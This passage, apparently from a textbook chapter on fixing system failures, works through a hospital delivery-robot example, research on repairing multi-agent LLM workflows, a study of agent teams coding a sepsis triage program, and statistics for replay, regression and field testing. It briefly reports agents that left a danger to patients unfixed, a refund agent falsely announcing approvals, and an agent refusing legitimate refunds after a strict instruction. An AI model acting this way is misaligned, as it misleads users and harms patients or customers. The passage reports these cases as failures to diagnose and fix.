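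The scan does slightly better, but the result depends on how the hospital makes it compulsory. A memo might only halve the failure rate, which would only halve the number of misplaced trays. A compartment that stays locked until the robot reads the right wristband could plausibly achieve the tenfold improvement. But nurses will need an override for damaged wristbands, and if they use it on 5% of the deliveries that reach the wrong ward, the risk returns to its original level.

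Unlike more frequent updates, the lock would also stop a tray loaded for the wrong patient, or one sent to a patient's old ward because she moved after the planner looked her up.

However, the lock does not prevent late deliveries. With the present record, robots arrive at the wrong ward on about 210 of every 100,000 deliveries. Scans keep the medicine in the tray on all but ten or eleven of those trips, but the patients it was meant for still get it late. A better record would cut the wrong trips to 30, so it is the better fix for delays.

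The hospital should therefore probably install the lock first, because a tray beside the wrong patient is more dangerous than a late one, and then improve the record. Doing both reduces the expected number of misplaced trays to 0.15 per 100,000 deliveries. Improving the record prevents nine misplaced trays per 100,000 deliveries if it is done first, but less than one if the lock is already installed. A manager who looked only at misplaced trays might then reject the better record, although it would still prevent about 180 late deliveries.

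### Fixes that researchers have measured

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?", which introduced the MAST taxonomy of multi-agent failures, tested two corrective actions on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Clearer role instructions raised the team's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new structure, in which the agents repeated their work until a reviewer was satisfied, raised it more, from 25.0% to 40.6%, but the team still failed most of the tasks.

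FlowFixer attempts repairs automatically. It writes a list of conditions that each step of a workflow should meet, checks which ones the failed run violated, and uses the violations to choose a faulty step and a root cause. In one workflow that planned a summer trip to Iceland, the itinerary had unsuitable activities and no hotels. FlowFixer traced both problems to an early step that split the request into subtasks. The prompt for that step did not tell the model to keep the traveller's constraints, so FlowFixer rewrote it.

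FlowFixer checks a repair for obvious mistakes before running the repaired workflow. In a question-answering workflow that crashed on badly formatted input, its first repair added a validation step but left the next step reading the original input, so nothing used the validation step's output. FlowFixer rejected this repair and placed the validation step between the input and the next step. This screening caught 85% of the repairs that would have failed, and almost all the repairs it rejected were faulty.

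FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 failures from three platforms, while six other methods repaired between 43.7% and 59.4%. The comparison suggests that diagnosis helps, but the percentages probably overstate how many repairs last. FlowFixer accepts a repair once the workflow succeeds on the inputs that made it fail. If a workflow fails half the time by chance, a useless repair has a 50% chance of passing on the first try, and the chance that at least one of three useless repairs passes is 88%. Ma and colleagues did not report how often the unrepaired workflows succeeded on a second run, or whether the repaired ones worked on new inputs.

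In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested fixes for a coordination problem. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much weight to give each goal.

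A team of one manager and eight coders usually caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the difference was about 59 percentage points. The manager gave each coder one module, and agents in teams tested the whole program on real data less often. They were also less likely to fix a danger to patients when they found one.

The table shows how much several changes improved the team's results, averaged across five Claude models. The last column estimates how much of each gain came from agents testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

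| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught, percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and had permission to change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. The National Patient Safety Foundation similarly advises hospitals to make one person with the authority to make changes responsible for each corrective action, because a committee dilutes accountability.

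The specification seems to work differently. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious within their own modules. This difference would explain why the combination did best.

Controlled comparisons showed the gains, but the explanation for them is less certain. Another language model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or found harm, and it had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgments. Catching more sepsis cases also means treating more patients who don't have it.

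A developer who changes models should test a fix again, because a fix that works for one model may not work for another. The safety lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams of Opus 4.6 still scored about 8 points below a single agent on safety, even with the combination.

### Testing a fix before release

The first test is to replay the original failure with the fix in place. For the misplaced tray, this means replaying the delivery with five-minute updates. The engineer also needs a placebo replay with hourly updates. If that delivery succeeds too, the replay has not reproduced the failure and cannot show that the fix works.

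One replay of each kind is enough for the delivery robot, but an agent that fails at random needs more. The refund agent announced a false approval in about one replay in ten, so even without a fix it would pass ten replays in a row 35% of the time. It takes 29 replays without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 10%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

The next step is to test variations of the original case. Suppose the record updates at 10:35 and 10:40, a patient moves at 10:37, and the planner looks her up at 10:39. The planner will still choose the wrong ward, and an engineer who replays only the original move at 10:10 will miss this failure. The engineer should also test patients who move twice, patients who move after the lookup, and two patients with the same name.

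A fix can also break something that used to work, which engineers call a **regression**. For example, a strict new instruction may stop a refund agent from announcing false approvals but also make it refuse legitimate refund requests. To check for regressions, the developer reruns cases that the old version handled correctly. If the fix breaks 1% of such cases, the developer needs to rerun about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

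Rare failures are harder to test. By the 3/*n* rule, the hospital would need about 200,000 deliveries without a misplaced tray to show that the rate is below 0.000015, the figure predicted for a better record. Even this test would be nearly useless, because a system with exactly that rate would average three misplaced trays over those deliveries and have only a 5% chance of passing.

After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. Cruise estimated in its recall filing with the US road-safety regulator that such a collision could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Proving by driving alone that the new rate was below one in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without such a collision, and the company's cars had driven only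 about five million. Engineers can test the change much sooner by replaying the recorded collision on the new software. They would also need to check for regressions, since a car that stays still after every minor bump could block an ambulance.

It is more practical to test the causes separately, because each is much more common than the failure. The hospital can test the record by checking the ward that the planner found against the time staff say each patient moved. In 50,000 lookups, it should find about 100 out-of-date entries with the old update interval and about 10 with the new one, a difference too large to be due to chance.

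To test the lock, staff can present the wrong wristband on purpose. If the compartment stays closed in all 600 trials, the lock's failure rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The trials need to take place on real wards with nurses free to use the override, since they may routinely bypass a lock that works perfectly.

The engineer then puts the measured rates back into the fault tree. This is far quicker than waiting for 200,000 deliveries, but the result still omits any cause missing from the tree.

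### Checking a fix in use

The hospital therefore has to keep checking the results after it installs the fix. The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes a process measure, which shows whether people carried out the action, from an outcome measure, which shows whether it worked. For a new device that encourages staff to clean their hands, the process measure might be whether they clean them in 95 of 100 observed encounters. The outcome measure might be a 20% fall in infections that staff pass to patients.

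For the tray compartment, the process measures are how often nurses scan the wristband and how often they override the lock. The natural outcome measure is the number of misplaced trays, but these are rare. A hospital with 100 deliveries a day would expect about four misplaced trays a year before the fix. A year with none would be good evidence of improvement, because that would happen only about 2% of the time at the old rate, but a year is a long time to wait.

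Counting the robots that arrive at the wrong ward is a quicker way to check whether the record has improved. At the old rate, the hospital would see about six a month, and with a better record it should see about one. The lock can log each mismatch automatically, so the hospital can learn from near misses without waiting for a patient to receive the wrong medicine.

ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for health care risk managers, recommends holding a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the investigation's last one, reviewing any recurrences, and confirming that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months. An agent can change much faster than a ward routine. A new model, prompt or tool can undo a fix immediately, so the developer should turn the original failure and its variants into tests and rerun them after every such change.
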